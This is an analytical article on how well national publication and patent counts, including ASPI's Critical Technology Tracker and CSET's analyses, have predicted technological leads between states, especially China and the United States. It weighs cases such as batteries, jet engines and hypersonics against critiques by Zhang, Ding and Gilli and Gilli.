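# How well publication and patent counts have predicted technological leads between states

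## What is counted, and what a technological lead is

A publication count is the number of scientific papers in a field that a database credits to a country. A patent count is the number of patents that the country's inventors or firms apply for or are granted. Governments and analysts use both to judge which country is ahead in a technology, largely because the data are public, cover most of the world and go back decades. A country has a technological lead when it can build or do something that another cannot yet match, as shown by working products or tests. A lead measured in time is called a lag, which is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level. The historical record, from Soviet science in the 1950s to current AI models, can be used to check whether the countries with more papers and patents also had better products, either at the time or some years later.

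### How the counts became official

The data for counting papers on a large scale date from the early 1960s, when Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information in Philadelphia began publishing the Science Citation Index, a register of which papers cite which. Garfield meant it for scientists searching the literature, but it also let anyone with a computer count papers and citations by country. In 1973 the National Science Board, the policymaking board of the US National Science Foundation, published the first *Science Indicators* report, and Congress wanted a new one every two years. Grupp and Mogee (2004), in *Indicators for National Science and Technology Policy*, trace the idea of science indicators to a wider enthusiasm for "social indicators", which were meant to measure the health of society as gross national product measured the economy. Francis Narin's firm Computer Horizons,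 later CHI Research, did much of the counting for the Foundation and went on to study the citations in patents.

The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, a member of the Board, attacked the publication figures in the early reports. Early editions assigned publications to countries without using the authors' addresses, and counted a third of the publications as British. Patent figures met with as much scepticism, and the Foundation had to run many studies to defend their use. Yet the patent figures showed Americans that Japan was a serious industrial competitor, which surprised many people at the time. Grupp and Mogee know of no national policy decision that depended on a publication or patent indicator. Officials mostly cite the figures to justify a decision or to support one side of a dispute.

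### Crediting a paper to a country

Databases assign a paper to a country by the institutional addresses its authors list, so a paper by a Chinese physicist at Stanford counts as American. The technical appendix to the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) acknowledges that an address can mislead, because some authors hold honorary posts and others have moved since they did the work.

There are two main ways to count a paper with authors in more than one country. Whole counting, also called full counting, gives each country one credit. Fractional counting divides a single credit among the authors' countries. If three authors work in the United States and one in China, whole counting gives each country 1, and fractional counting gives the United States 0.75 and China 0.25. Some analysts divide the credit by institution instead of by author, and others would give the two countries half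 each. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) suggests that the two methods may measure different things, with whole counting measuring participation. The National Science Board uses fractional counting to measure each country's contribution to world output and whole counting to measure international collaboration. It cautions readers against comparing the two sets of figures.

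Papers vary widely in value, so analysts usually count citations too. A country's highly cited share is its share of the most cited papers in a field, often the top 10 percent. The RAND researcher Jon Schmid, who devised a counting method for the US Defense Department, shows how the cutoff works in *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*. An AI paper from 2015 needed more than 18 citations by August 2019 to be in the world's top 10 percent. Germany published 1,060 AI papers in 2015, and 210 of them passed that threshold.

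In an invented example, country A publishes 1,000 papers in a field, 10 percent of them highly cited, and country B publishes 600, 20 percent of them highly cited. A leads in publications, but B leads in highly cited papers, 120 to 100. If A's output grows to 1,300 papers and its highly cited share stays at 10 percent, A has 130 highly cited papers and leads on both counts, although a paper from B is still twice as likely to be highly cited. So "ahead in highly cited research" can mean that a country produces more of the world's highly cited papers or that a larger share of its own papers are highly cited, and news reports do not always make clear which.

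In 2022, the counting method determined whether China or the United States ranked first in the top 1 percent of papers by citations. NISTEP's *科学技術指標2022* (2022), the yearly indicators of Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, put China ahead for the first time, using fractional counting. China had 27.2 percent of those papers for 2018 to 2020 and the United States 24.9 percent, according to a *Science* news item that Library Learning Space (2022) reposted. By whole counting, the United States was still slightly ahead. NISTEP's *「科学研究のベンチマーキング 2023」を公表します* (2023), a press release on the institute's next survey, put China first under both methods for 2019 to 2021.

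Adjusting for field can have the same effect. Biologists cite more than mathematicians do, so analysts often compare a paper only with others in its own field. Physics World's *China overtakes the US in terms of research quality, finds study* describes work by Caroline Wagner and two colleagues, who left out that adjustment because they considered it unsuitable for comparing whole countries. They found that 1.67 percent of Chinese papers from 2019 were among the world's most cited 1 percent, against 1.62 percent of American ones. With the adjustment, the United States was ahead.

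Countries also differ in how often they cite their own research. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025) looks at each country's papers in the most-cited tenth and gives the share of their citations that came from the same country. China's share was 67 percent, up from 41 percent ten years earlier, and the United States' was 23 percent. China's share is higher partly because it publishes more. The Association of American Universities quotes the National Science Board's count for 2024, in which China wrote 31 percent of the world's science and engineering papers and the United States 12 percent. If researchers paid no attention to borders, home citations would run at about those rates, but both countries' actual rates are about twice as high. Two-fifths of China's papers in the most-cited tenth now get at least 80 percent of their citations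 at home. This doesn't mean the papers are bad, but it makes a country's share of highly cited papers a weaker guide to what researchers elsewhere think of them.

### Choosing the field and the threshold

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has counted papers for American policymakers for years and is unusually frank about how much the results depend on the analyst's choices. One choice is how finely to divide science into fields. In *Comparing the United States' and China's Leading Roles in the Landscape*, Toney and Flagg (2021) sorted nearly 105 million publications into 126,915 clusters of papers that cite one another, then merged the clusters into 250 districts and then into 25 regions. They identified the country with the most papers at each level.

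| Level | China leads | United States leads | Another country leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 regions | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| 250 districts | 127 | 122 | 1 |
| 126,915 clusters | 36,125 | 46,837 | 42,526 |

Every row groups the same papers at a different level of detail. At the coarsest level, China leads in the most regions, and no country other than China and the United States leads in any. At the finest, the United States leads in the most clusters, and third countries together lead in more than China does. The bottom row is probably more useful, because a technology that worries a defence ministry is usually closer in size to a cluster than to a region, but a few dozen papers can change the leader of a cluster.

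Counts of highly cited papers also depend on the citation threshold. In its guidance on research output, CSET reports that China's share of AI papers in the top 10 percent by citations passed the American share in 2016. In an earlier brief, CSET used the top 5 percent and found the two countries level only in 2019. Some of the three-year difference may come from changes in the data between the two analyses. At 13 leading AI conferences in 2019, the United States still had 51 percent of the papers and China had 31 percent. Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers count for both countries, and in 2021 they made up 28 percent of the highly cited American AI papers and about 17 percent of the Chinese ones.

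CSET also compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that ranks countries by highly cited papers in critical technologies. For 2018 to 2022, the institute put China ahead in machine learning and roughly level with the United States in natural language processing. CSET's data put the United States ahead in both, even though China led in AI as a whole. CSET used a different database, its own field-of-study labels instead of keyword searches, whole instead of fractional counting, and a different pool of papers for setting the citation threshold. Because the methods differed in all four ways at once, the comparison doesn't show which differences changed the result.

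### Crediting a patent to a country

A patent gives its owner a temporary right to stop others from making or selling an invention. In return, the owner discloses how it works. An application shows that someone thought the invention was worth the fee, while a grant, which often comes years later, shows that an examiner agreed it was new.

Inventors file first and most often at home, so counts from the US patent office overstate American invention, and Canadian invention too. *The Worldwide Count of Priority Patents* (de Rassenfosse, Dernis and colleagues, 2012) addresses this bias by counting each invention's first application, its priority filing, at whichever office received it. This method covers small firms and poorer countries better, but it mixes trivial inventions with important ones and reflects the quirks of each national patent system. A stricter measure uses patent families, meaning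 all the patents filed in different countries on the same invention. The triadic count includes only families whose owners applied in both Europe and Japan and won a grant in the United States. Few people pay for that unless they expect the invention to earn money. However, triadic data appear after about 40 months, compared with about 18 for priority filings, so an analyst who waits for triadic data is looking at inventions more than three years old.

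A patent can also be counted under the inventor's country, where the work was done, or the applicant's country, where the owner is. For some countries the two counts differ widely. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite an estimate that foreign companies apply for more than 30 percent of Belgian inventors' patents.

Schmid credits patents to the owner's country and then corrects for quality with family size, which he takes as the number of countries in which the owner filed:

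$$\text{adjusted patents} = \text{patents} \times \frac{\text{country's average family size}}{\text{world average family size}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world average patent family size is 1.8. A country with 9,000 patents and an average family size of 1.2 falls to 6,000, while one with 4,000 patents and an average of 3 rises to about 6,700 and takes the lead. For AI patents between 2000 and 2018, the correction mostly raised the American figure and lowered the Chinese one. The correction assumes that owners file abroad because an invention is good, but a firm with a huge home market may have less reason to file abroad.

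The official American figures for AI show how much the measures can differ. According to the National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026), patent offices worldwide granted about 110,000 AI patent families in 2024. Inventors in China received three-quarters of them and inventors in the United States 7,600, or about 7 percent. At the US patent office, American inventors received 12,000 AI patents and Japanese inventors 2,700. Of the American AI families granted in 2021, 1.73 percent were among the world's most-cited 1 percent, which is above average but down from 2.74 percent in 2010. Small numbers can distort the citation measure. In advanced nuclear technology, Denmark's score for 2021 was 33.33, meaning that a third of its patents were in the top 1 percent. This would happen if it had three patents and other inventors cited one of them heavily.

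### Three kinds of lead

CSET states that research output is not the same as technology leadership. Research is only one input, and in fields where armed forces or companies do most of the work, much of it is never published. Schmid writes that his method captures a country's ability to advance a technology but leaves out what a state buys, copies or steals, as happened with atomic weapons and rockets after the Second World War. A country may be able to build a rocket even if the original research was done elsewhere. Evidence of a lead therefore has to come from sources other than the counts, and which sources to use depends on the kind of lead.

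A country leads in performance if it has demonstrated the best machine, chip or model. The evidence is either a test of rival products on equal terms or the date when a product of a given standard first reached a customer, which is more reliable than the date it was announced. If a firm in one country delivers a memory chip in 1980 and a foreign rival delivers an equivalent one in 1982, the lag is two years.

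A lead in production is the ability to make a product in quantity, at a tolerable cost and with few defects. A laboratory can hold the world record with a device that no factory can reproduce. The evidence for a production lead is output and market share. According to the National Science Board, China accounted for 30 percent of the value added in world semiconductor manufacturing in 2024, Taiwan for 22 percent, the United States for 19 percent and South Korea for 11 percent. These shares combine the most advanced chips with the cheapest, so they don't show who makes the best ones. Tariffs and subsidies, as well as skill, also affect market share.

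Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users through an economy or an armed force. A country can lead in diffusion with technology that others invented. Researchers usually measure diffusion with surveys of firms and inventories of equipment. In one American survey, 20 percent of software companies reported using AI in production between 2020 and 2022. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because respondents in different countries seem to have different ideas of what counts as new, as the National Science Board notes of innovation surveys.

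As a measure of a technological lead, facilities fall somewhere between publication or patent counts and products. Schmid suggests that anyone assessing hypersonic weapons should count wind tunnels as well as papers, since a country without wind tunnels will struggle to test a design.

### Match, false alarm and miss

Every historical case can be tested the same way, by comparing what the counts showed at the time with what independent evidence, such as products, deliveries or trials, showed later. If the two agree, the result is a match, even if neither shows a lead. A lead that appears only in the counts is a false alarm, and one that appears only in the later evidence is a miss. The result can differ by kind of lead, so the same counts may be a match for production and a false alarm for performance.

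The condition "at the time" is stricter than it looks, because statisticians revise their figures for past years. The National Science Board removes journals and conference papers that fail its quality checks, and when the database's owner drops a title, the Board also deletes it from all earlier years. For 2008 to 2023, this filtering removed about 13 percent of India's articles and 7 percent of China's. A series downloaded today may therefore differ considerably from the one an official saw at the time. The database also includes only papers with an English title and abstract, which lowers the figures for China and Japan by an unknown amount.

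Timing also makes it hard to judge whether a count predicted a lead. Research can take ten years or more to become a product, so a count that looks like a false alarm after three years may prove correct after twelve. But an analyst who can wait indefinitely can claim that almost any count was right, so a verdict needs to specify a date.

Even careful verdicts on famous cases cannot give a success rate, because people chose the cases after they knew the outcomes. Suppose the counts pointed the right way in 30 of 40 technologies, but historians write up eight of the ten failures, which make better stories, and only two of the successes. Their readers would find the counts right in two cases out of ten, when the true figure is three in four. The bias can just as easily run the other way, for example if a statistical agency defending its budget keeps citing a success such as Japan. To get an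 unbiased rate, someone would have to fix the list of technologies, the counting method and the deadline in advance, and then score every technology on the list.

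## The case that publication and patent counts give early warning

Most people who rely on counts claim that papers show who will be ahead in some years' time, not who is ahead today. If that is true, counts are very useful, because a government that learns of a rival's lead only when the product appears has lost the years in which it could have responded. The best-known version of the argument comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), the Canberra think tank whose rankings CSET compared with its own. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) ranked countries by highly cited papers in 44 technologies, and ASPI has updated the ranking several times since. A fair test of counts requires a list of technologies, a counting method and a deadline, and the tracker provides only the first two.

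### From papers to products

The argument starts with a government paying for laboratories and doctoral students. Some of the students stay, train others and turn a mediocre institute into a good one. Good institutes produce findings, a few of which lead to inventions that firms patent and eventually turn into products. Each step takes years, so highly cited papers should increase first, patents next and products last. Narin and Frame made a similar case about Japan in the 1980s. In *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker*, Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024) estimate that a developing country needs about 20 years to build world-class research, and they warn governments that they can't turn research strength on and off like a tap.

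The evidence is best for the step from papers to patents. Gaida and colleagues cite research showing that patents refer to 80 percent of the papers in the top 0.01 percent by citations, 60 percent of those in the top 0.1 percent and 40 percent of those in the top 1 percent. Patents almost never refer to papers in the bottom half. Patents that cite papers directly are also worth 26 percent more than comparable patents that don't. These findings are a good reason to count only highly cited papers, although the tracker's cutoff of 10 percent is much looser than the cutoffs in that research.

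The figures also don't show who benefits. A Korean company can read a Chinese paper and patent something based on it. The argument that a country's papers lead to its own products therefore depends on people and institutions, which move less easily than published findings. China provides some evidence for this link. Since 1985 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, probably the world's largest research organisation, has encouraged its institutes to go into business. By its own count, its research had led to more than 2,000 companies by 2022, including the computer maker Lenovo, which it helped to create.

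### How the tracker works

For each technology, ASPI writes a search query for the Web of Science, a large database of papers and their citations. In the first edition, the queries found 2.2 million papers from 2018 to 2022, ranging from 871 for one technology to 526,738 for another. Writing the queries is fiddly because fields can use the same word for different things. Engineers call small satellites "microsatellites", for example, while geneticists use the word for a repeating stretch of DNA. ASPI keeps the queries secret so that nobody can tailor papers to them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

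ASPI then keeps the most-cited 10 percent of the papers and uses fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper among its authors and splits an author's share again if the author lists several institutions. ASPI ranks first the country with the most credit over five years.

A second measure, "technology monopoly risk", rates how concentrated the research is. A technology is high risk if the leading country has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions and at least three times the highly cited output of its nearest rival. Medium risk requires at least five institutions and twice the output. The leader must meet both conditions, so a technology is still low risk if the leader has 3.5 times its rival's output but only four of the top ten institutions. The word "monopoly" is misleading, since the measure concerns papers that anyone with a subscription can read. ASPI intends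 the rating as a warning of possible future dominance.

| Edition | Papers from | Technologies | China leads | Share | High monopoly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2018–2022 | 44 | 37 | 84% | 8 |
| Expanded list, 2023 | 2018–2022 | 64 | 52 | 81% | 14 |
| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 89% | 24 |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 89% | 33 |
| March 2026 | 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 93% | 41 |

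The December 2025 result comes from *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an announcement in ASPI's online magazine, The Strategist. It reported that in the latest edition China had overtaken the United States in three more fields: natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. The number of technologies in which China leads rose from 57 to 66 between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but the list had grown by ten technologies and China's share of it hardly changed.

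The longer trend is much more striking. Wong Leung and colleagues extended the data back to 2003 and found that the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies in 2003–2007 and China in three. No plausible change in counting rules would remove a reversal that large. The monopoly measure is more sensitive to those rules. In 2024 ASPI began to count each University of California campus separately, but it still counted the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with about 113 institutes, as one institution. Splitting a large American university system can remove it from a top ten and make room for a Chinese university, so some of the rise from 14 high-risk technologies to 24 may come from the change in counting.

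### Where China leads in papers and is still catching up

In the 2024 report, Wong Leung and colleagues are more candid than the headlines about the tracker on the difference between China's research lead and what China can build. They write that China is sometimes ahead in research *because* it is behind in the technology and is spending heavily to catch up.

Proponents' main example is aircraft engines. In 2003–2007 the top two institutions in the field were NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2019–2023 the top ten were all Chinese, led by the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. China passed the United States in yearly highly cited papers in 2011. American applicants filed more patent families each year until 2019 and held more active ones until 2021, but by 2022 China led on both measures. China's lead in papers came about nine years before its lead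 in yearly patent filings, as proponents would expect.

Chinese engines have been slower to follow the country's research. In 2023 Gaida and colleagues mentioned reports of unreliable Chinese jet engines and noted that China had relied entirely on American and Swedish firms for the steel in high-performance engine bearings. They point out that research and manufacturing call for different skills, and that much of what an engine maker knows is not written down. *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, e-mc2.gr's repost of a *Nature* news article about the 2025 edition, quotes an expert who still used engines as the example of papers that need not lead to engineering proficiency.

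Wong Leung and colleagues name three more fields in which China leads in research but the United States has the more advanced technology: high-specification machining, advanced composite materials, and hypersonic detection and tracking. They judge China to be strong in both research and technology for drones, and Chinese factories make 90 percent of the commercial drones used in the United States.

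The American figures are also hard to interpret. US research in several military fields peaked earlier than China's, and some of it may since have moved into classified or company laboratories. A falling American share could mean either that the Americans have lost interest or that they have made enough progress to stop publishing.

All this is sensible, but it weakens the warning. If a large research lead can mean either that a country is ahead or that it is behind and trying hard to catch up, an official can't tell which from the count alone. ASPI could tell which was true for drones and for jet engines because it already knew who made good ones.

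### Dating the best matches

The tracker's defenders can point to several industries in which China did well in both research and products. These cases are evidence of early warning only if the success in research came first.

Batteries are the best example. In 2003 American institutions produced 30 percent of the highly cited battery research and Chinese institutions 10 percent. China passed the United States in 2013, and by 2023 it had 75 percent to America's 5 percent. Chinese firms made 77 percent of the world's electric-vehicle batteries in 2022 (Ezell 2024, *How Innovative Is China in the Electric Vehicle and Battery Industries?*), so a forecast of Chinese leadership based on the 2013 counts would have been correct. China took the research lead nine years before that production figure, though its production lead must have begun before 2022.

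It is less clear that research caused the success. The Chinese government decided more than 20 years ago to become a leader in electric vehicles. In 2007 it appointed Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer, as science minister, and from 2009 to 2022 it reportedly spent $29 billion on subsidies and tax breaks for the industry. Both the papers and the factories may have resulted from that decision. This makes little difference for forecasting, since publication counts can give equally good warning whether or not the research caused the success. But it matters for ASPI's advice that democracies should spend more on research, because a country that funded research without subsidizing the industry might get only more papers.

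For **electric vehicles** themselves, only patent counts are available. *Can China Innovate in EVs?* (2024), an event page of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports that China's share of patents in electric propulsion rose from 2.4 percent in 2010 to 26.9 percent in 2020. By Ezell's figures, Chinese firms made 62 percent of the world's electric vehicles in 2022. The patent trend correctly indicated China's rise, but a reader who took the 2020 share at face value would have expected China to be one of several large producers, not to make most of the world's electric vehicles two years later.

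In **solar cells**, China's growth in manufacturing seems to have come before its lead in research, which is the wrong order for the theory that publications give early warning. Wong Leung and colleagues find a "remarkable correlation" between research and manufacturing: in the early 2000s the United States, Japan and Germany held the top three places in both, in that order, and China later passed all three. China overtook the United States in highly cited solar research in 2014. By the same account, though, its share of the industry was already growing through the financial crisis of 2007–08, when American private investment suffered, and kept growing as subsidies ended in Japan and Germany. They don't say when China became the largest producer. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), by the US congressional commission USCC, describes China's usual pattern as one in which "innovation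 follows manufacturing" and advances in one industry set off advances in neighbouring ones. Where that is right, manufacturing output would give earlier warning than citations.

**5G** fits the theory better. China passed the United States in radiofrequency communication research in 2014 or 2015 (the 2024 report gives both years), and by early 2023 ASPI was citing 5G as an industry dominated by one or two countries. The research lead probably came first. But Huawei, the company most associated with Chinese 5G, ranked only 58th among institutions in 2019–2023 and did not appear at all in 2003–2007. The national count correctly indicated China's lead, but an analyst using the institutional rankings to decide which organization to watch would have chosen Xidian University over Huawei.

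ASPI makes its boldest claim about hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. In August 2021 China tested a nuclear-capable hypersonic glide vehicle, reportedly surprising American intelligence. Gaida and colleagues write that the advance would have been less surprising if a tool like theirs had existed two years before their report, because China had 48 percent of highly cited research on "advanced aircraft engines (incl. hypersonics)" and 58 percent of that on coatings, which help a vehicle withstand heat.

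However, those shares cover 2018 to 2022, so some of the papers came out after the test, and the earlier ones gained more citations after it. ASPI's later data, which cover a longer period, support its case somewhat, since they date China's lead in aircraft engines to 2011, ten years before the test. ASPI can't give a year for a lead in hypersonics itself. Its nearest category, hypersonic detection and tracking, contains only 398 highly cited papers from 21 years, and it covers finding the weapons, not building them.

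The engine figure is also hard to interpret because the category included both jet engines and hypersonics. An official in 2021 could not have known that the 48 percent was a correct sign of a glide vehicle but a false sign of world-class jet engines. Other public evidence was more specific. An analyst would have learned more from reading one Chinese paper from 2018, which described a hypersonic design, than from counting thousands of papers. Gaida and colleagues themselves mention that paper, along with footage on Chinese state television that year of balloons carrying what appear to have been test models.

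The tracker's rankings also fit one case outside China. Iran ranked fourth in drone research in 2011–2015, and Russia later used Iranian drones in its invasion of Ukraine. But ASPI calculated that ranking in 2024, when the drones were already well known.

### A check against ten industries

A better check would judge Chinese industries by their products, without selecting only the successes. ITIF spent 20 months on a study close to this, *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024). ITIF judged innovation by whether Chinese firms win markets with products that are new to the world, or nearly so, rather than by patents and research spending, arguing that strong figures "are not necessarily a sign of true innovation performance". ITIF wants Washington to treat China as a serious threat, so it has no obvious reason to understate Chinese strength.

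ITIF found China ahead in nuclear power, level in electric vehicles and batteries, near the lead in robotics, displays, AI and quantum technology, and behind in chemicals, machine tools, semiconductors and biotechnology. The table compares six of these findings with the closest categories in ASPI's edition from the same summer. The categories match only roughly. Biotechnology, for example, is much broader than synthetic biology.

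| ITIF industry | ITIF's verdict on China | Closest ASPI category | China's papers as a multiple of nearest rival's | Year China passed the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Ahead | Nuclear energy | 1.7 | 2019 |
| Electric vehicles and batteries | Level | Electric batteries | 6.6 | 2013 |
| Robotics | Near the lead | Advanced robotics | 1.8 | 2019 |
| Chemicals | Behind | Continuous-flow chemical synthesis | 2.3 | 2018 |
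| Biotechnology | Behind | Synthetic biology | 4.4 | 2016 |
| Machine tools | Behind | High-specification machining | 3.4 | 2012 |

As of 2024, the size of China's research lead in a field was a poor guide to whether it led the matching industry. A fairly regular delay between research leads and product leads would put the industries with the oldest and largest research leads furthest along. China took the research lead in machining in 2012, however, and still lagged in machine tools twelve years later. In nuclear energy, where ITIF puts China ahead, its research lead is the smallest in the table and one of the two newest. Six rough pairings are limited evidence, and ITIF expects Chinese firms to equal or pass Western ones within a decade or so, which would mean that several more of the research leads had been followed by product leads.

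### Zhang's objections and the missing deadline

Marina Yue Zhang, who studies Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, published the fullest early criticism of the tracker a few weeks after its launch. Zhang (2023) calls inferring technological dominance from research output "a case of equivocation". China has very large numbers of researchers, who mostly cost less than those in rich countries, and its universities reward them for climbing rankings, so one would expect a large output of papers. She adds that counting self-citations favours big organisations. ASPI counts them, arguing that they can be legitimate, and concedes that researchers tend to cite others from their own country. The Japanese figures on home citation suggest that this tendency matters a good deal for China.

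Zhang's more interesting objection is that companies learn to make things over decades of their own research and development, and established firms protect what they know with many overlapping patents. Because China started late, she argues, it has few advantages in older industries such as semiconductors and pharmaceuticals. She says, without giving a source, that under 4 percent of Chinese university research has turned into industrial capability. ITIF's findings a year later fit her argument quite well, as it found China behind in the industries that include both of her examples. Electric car batteries also fit, if they count as a new industry in which incumbents had less of a head start.

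ASPI does not seem to have answered Zhang directly, but it has a general reply to such criticism. *Could've seen it coming*, an article in The Strategist, says that high-impact research "isn't the full picture" but is a leading indicator at the start of a technology's life. The article claims that the tracker had made the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek foreseeable. Wong Leung and colleagues also say that the tracker is meant to show strategic intent and potential future capability, not the current state of play.

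That position is reasonable, and it answers the crudest criticism, that China leads in papers on things it can't yet make. But because it has no deadline, it is hard to name a result that would count against it. ASPI can say that any missing products are still coming. It can also point to older papers when a country has the products without the recent papers, as it does for Taiwan, which ranked third in chip research in 2003–2007 and now ranks seventh.

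American research leads of the early 2000s are harder to explain this way. In 2003 American institutions wrote over 80 percent of the highly cited papers on drone swarms and collaborative robots, and the United States also led in solar and battery research. On the theory's timetable, those should have become industrial leads in the following decade or so, but China took over all three industries instead. ASPI would say that the United States let its advantage lapse, and that the direction of a country's share matters as well as its level. That may well be true, but then forecasters have to specify in advance whether they are relying on the level or the direction.

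Whether the forecast for jet engines failed depends on how long a research lead is given to produce a lead in products. China took the research lead in 2011, so the forecast failed in 2021 if the limit is ten years, fails this year if it is 15, and remains open until 2031 if it is 20. The forecast for batteries succeeds under all three limits. ASPI's data would also support a wider test, because they show China ahead of the United States in research in 28 of the 64 technologies in 2013–2017. One could compare how often China leads in products in 2027 among those 28 and among the 36 in which it was not yet ahead. If it leads no more often among the 28, the early research leads gave no warning, whatever happens later. It would also be worth checking whether a list of the industries that Beijing was subsidising in 2015 would have predicted China's product leads just as well.

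## The case that counts measure effort rather than capability

Several political scientists think paper and patent counts mostly record how hard a country is trying. Defenders of the counts can say that China's jet engines need a few more years to catch up with its research, but these critics think that misses the point. Jeffrey Ding thinks national strength depends more on how well a country spreads technology. Andrea and Mauro Gilli think the ability to build complex weapons depends on experience that nobody can write down. Michael Beckley thinks totals of any kind overstate the strength of large, inefficient countries. These arguments are separate and in places conflict.

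### Ding on spreading technology

Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that assessments of national technology put too much weight on inventing things and too little on getting people to use them. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A state's ability to produce inventions (its innovation capacity) and its ability to spread them through the economy (its diffusion capacity) are different things, and they sometimes diverge widely.
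2. Long-run economic growth depends more on spreading technology than on inventing it.
3. Papers, patents and research budgets measure inventing.
4. So these measures overstate the prospects of a state that invents much better than it spreads. Ding calls this gap a diffusion deficit.

Ding limits the first premise in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), where he says that the two capacities often go together because the country that invents something gets a head start in using it. The argument therefore matters only for countries where the two differ widely, and an analyst has to show that a country has such a gap before using it to discount that country's paper count.

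He supports the second premise with an estimate that over 90 percent of productivity improvements in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cites a study in which research spending and patenting tracked later productivity changes less well than measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated. This is evidence against using patents to predict growth, but much weaker evidence about whether they predict which state will build better technology.

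His main historical warning is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and American policymakers worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. The figures that alarmed them measured spending and graduates, not papers or patents. One comparison of countries across nine technologies ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. In 1969 the CIA could not find one major branch of industry in which average Soviet technology matched that of the United States or Western Europe.

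 The case shows that measures of effort misled American officials. It leaves open whether a paper count would have misled them too.

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* covers a longer period. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the top chemists, but American firms spread basic chemical processes and machine tools across many industries, and the United States became the leading economy. Ding gives a similar account of Japanese electronics and American computing a century later. Reviewers in a journal roundtable on the book mostly find its history persuasive (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*).

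In his 2024 essay, Ding reports that China ranked 83rd in the world on the International Telecommunication Union's index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places below the United States. He adds that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software, though he treats high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions. He also compares the number of universities able to train average AI engineers, counting any university that employs at least one researcher who has published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, 29 Chinese universities met that standard, compared with 159 American ones.

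The university figure is odd evidence against publication counts because it is itself a publication count. Ding counts the universities that publish any papers instead of the total number of papers, which is a sensible way to measure breadth. But this gives a university with 200 computing students the same weight as one with 5,000, and the figure is now five years old. The robot evidence is more outdated. The International Federation of Robotics counted 470 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China in 2023, against 295 in the United States. In the Sinica podcast interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asks Ding whether China may at last be closing the deficit.

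Even with perfect indicators, the argument would not apply to every technology that worries a government. A state needs only a few reconnaissance satellites, and it can deter an enemy with a modest number of nuclear missiles, whatever machinery its own factories use. An analyst in 1957 who looked only at how widely technology had spread through Soviet industry would have judged Soviet growth correctly but badly underestimated Soviet rockets. Ding (2023) accepted this limit in testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, saying that his argument concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

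He also doesn't dispute that China is good at inventing. By his account, the counts may be a fair guide to who leads in performance and still overstate diffusion.

### Gilli and Gilli on what nobody can write down

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, make the more damaging argument, because it applies to performance. They argue that a rising power trying to copy the most advanced American weapons faces a much harder task than imitators did before the First World War.

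Their starting point is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Parts can interfere with one another, and *n* parts can form this many pairs:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A system with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

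They argue that complexity creates two obstacles to copying. The first is that a copier needs laboratories, test sites, machine tools and trained people to make use of someone else's design, which economists call absorptive capacity. Before 1914, a good general industry provided most of this, and car makers could switch to aircraft engines within a year. Modern weapons need equipment that has no civilian use. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them.

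The other obstacle is that much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning people acquire it by doing the work and can't fully put it into words. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Their best example is Fogbank, a material the United States had used in its own nuclear warheads but failed to remake in the 1990s and again in 2005. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. The knowledge is also spread among many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could take only a small part of it.

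They test the theory on two attempts to catch up.

| | Germany and the battleship *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's product in service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower's answer | Comparable ships in three to five years | J-20, commissioned in 2017 and still inferior |
| Access to foreign designs | Limited, and largely unused | Some 50 terabytes of stolen data, a crashed F-117, Russian licences and training |
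| Growth of follower's economy | 88% (1890–1916) | 3,092% (1991–2017) |
| Evidence on performance | Similar hit rates at Jutland in 1916 | Weak engines, and poor stealth from the sides and rear |

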